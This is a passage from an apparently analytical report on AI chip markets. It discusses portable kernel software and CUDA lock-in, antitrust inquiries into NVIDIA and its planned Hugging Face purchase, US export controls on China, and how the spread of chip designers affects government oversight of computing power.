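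Scarcity also affects who benefits from portable software. If AMD's software improves but the company can't make more chips, more buyers compete for the same supply and AMD can charge more. At e = 0.8, it could raise the $28,000 price to almost $32,000 before the buyer's saving disappeared. AMD's shareholders would then get most of the benefit. The market was tight enough in 2026 that GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI.

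Portable code is still useful in a shortage, because a company can use whatever chips are available. It may be able to start a project months earlier on AMD's chips than on NVIDIA's, and waiting for NVIDIA's could hurt it more than a 20% loss of speed. Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip also lets it match each workload to the chip that suits it best.

Competition among chip designers could eventually bring in another manufacturer. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that Google might have to use Intel's factories to meet its goals. That would make the industry less dependent on TSMC, but the cause would be Google's enormous orders, which kernel languages have done little to bring about.

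### Antitrust inquiries

France's competition authority warned in a 2024 opinion on generative AI about the industry's dependence on NVIDIA's CUDA software. The opinion was advisory and didn't find that NVIDIA had broken the law.

The US Justice Department has spent years investigating NVIDIA's business practices, and the investigation was still open in late October 2026, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). The department is also reviewing NVIDIA's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, whose website is one of the main places where developers share AI models. It is examining whether the deal would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* adds that officials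 are concerned about pressure on customers.

The reported questions about Hugging Face concern distribution more than CUDA, but distribution can also affect which chips developers choose. Small developers often start with a shared model and the software that comes with it. If that software were fast on NVIDIA's chips at release but reached AMD's a month later, those developers would have another reason to choose NVIDIA. NVIDIA says Hugging Face will work with other chip and cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). A regulator that approved the deal could make this promise binding, but Hugging Face could keep it and still support AMD's chips much later or less well than NVIDIA's.

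NVIDIA could cite Triton and the large TPU orders in its defence as evidence that customers can leave. But the break-even formula suggests that leaving is harder for smaller customers, because a buyer of 1,000 chips can't spend years building software for four kinds of chip the way Anthropic can. An investigator would therefore learn more from small and medium-sized customers than from the well-known contracts.

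Regulators would also find it hard to design a remedy for CUDA. They could strike out the licence term against translating compiled code, which would remove a legal risk for projects such as ZLUDA. But a legal order can't create fast kernels for AMD chips, and most of CUDA's advantage comes from years of work by NVIDIA and its users. If investigators found that NVIDIA had penalised customers who also buy other chips, banning that practice might do more.

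### Export controls when China needs CUDA less

US export controls limit the AI chips that companies can sell to China. CUDA made these limits more effective, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy NVIDIA's chips also had to replace the software it had written for them. DeepSeek's Ascend tools reduce the work of replacing that software.

NVIDIA's position in China has already weakened. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook it during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power there, measured by rated speed. Tom's Hardware puts NVIDIA's market share at just under 60% and says Chinese chip makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. That share probably counts chips regardless of speed, which could explain why NVIDIA still leads. The US government allowed exports of the H200 in December 2025, but Chinese companies could not order it until several months later, and then only for certain institutions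 and uses. NVIDIA assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

Opponents of the controls argue that the controls push Chinese companies to build the software they need to stop depending on NVIDIA. The formula supports part of this argument. A company that can't buy NVIDIA's chips at any price has no cheaper alternative to porting, so it will pay for porting even when e is low. It will still have the ported software if the US relaxes the controls, so NVIDIA may not win back all of its old customers.

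Supporters of the controls can reply that hardware still limits China more than software does, and the figures support them for now. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If better software got 30% more work out of each chip, China would gain the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, or 1.3% of what NVIDIA shipped that quarter. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As China's software improves, the controls depend more on restricting chip-making equipment and advanced memory, and less on the inconvenience of leaving CUDA. If Chinese factories learn to make good chips in large numbers, having software ready for them will matter much more than it does today.

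### Oversight of computing power

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI often focus on chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and they are easier to count than programs. People disagree about whether having more chip designers would be good for oversight.

The case for having more chip designers is that NVIDIA has a lot of private power. During a shortage, it influences which companies and countries can build large AI systems, and it can raise prices or favour customers who buy its other products. Customers with a realistic alternative can refuse its terms. A government may also be uneasy about relying on one company both for chips and for information about who has them.

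On the other hand, officials can supervise one dominant designer more easily than many. A rule that made NVIDIA report its large sales, or add a feature that checks a chip's location, would have covered about 65% of the computing power in Voronoi's count. Extending the rule to Google, AMD and Amazon would have raised that to 97%. Four American companies are still few enough to supervise, so this approach could work even if computing power were moderately spread among designers. Supervision would be harder if many of the roughly 150 companies that 虎嗅网 says are developing AI chips succeeded.

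Custom chips are already harder to count than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA, which reports its revenue from computing chips and has disclosed some shipment figures, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, which rely on indirect evidence. Developers also often don't disclose which chips they used, and Hugging Face argues that disclosure should become normal practice. A government could require companies to report these figures, so it wouldn't have to preserve NVIDIA's dominance to get them.

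Concentration in the chip market hasn't made chips easy to trace. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. NVIDIA dominated the market at the time, but the chips passed through dealers and other countries.

Better software creates a different problem for rules based on a chip's rated speed. AMD's MI355X ran DeepSeek V4 Pro 110 times as fast after 26 days of software work, though its rated speed did not change. A limit on rated speed is easy to apply, but rated speed can be a poor guide to a chip's actual performance once somebody has written good kernels for it. Rules based on the total operations in a training run avoid some of this difficulty and apply to any maker's chip.

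Regulators could also rely more on TSMC and the large cloud companies, whose positions depend much less on CUDA. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. But a developer with portable software can split its work among several clouds and kinds of chip, as Anthropic already does for commercial reasons, so no single provider sees its total computing power. To measure that total, a regulator would need reports from all of the developer's providers or from the developer itself.
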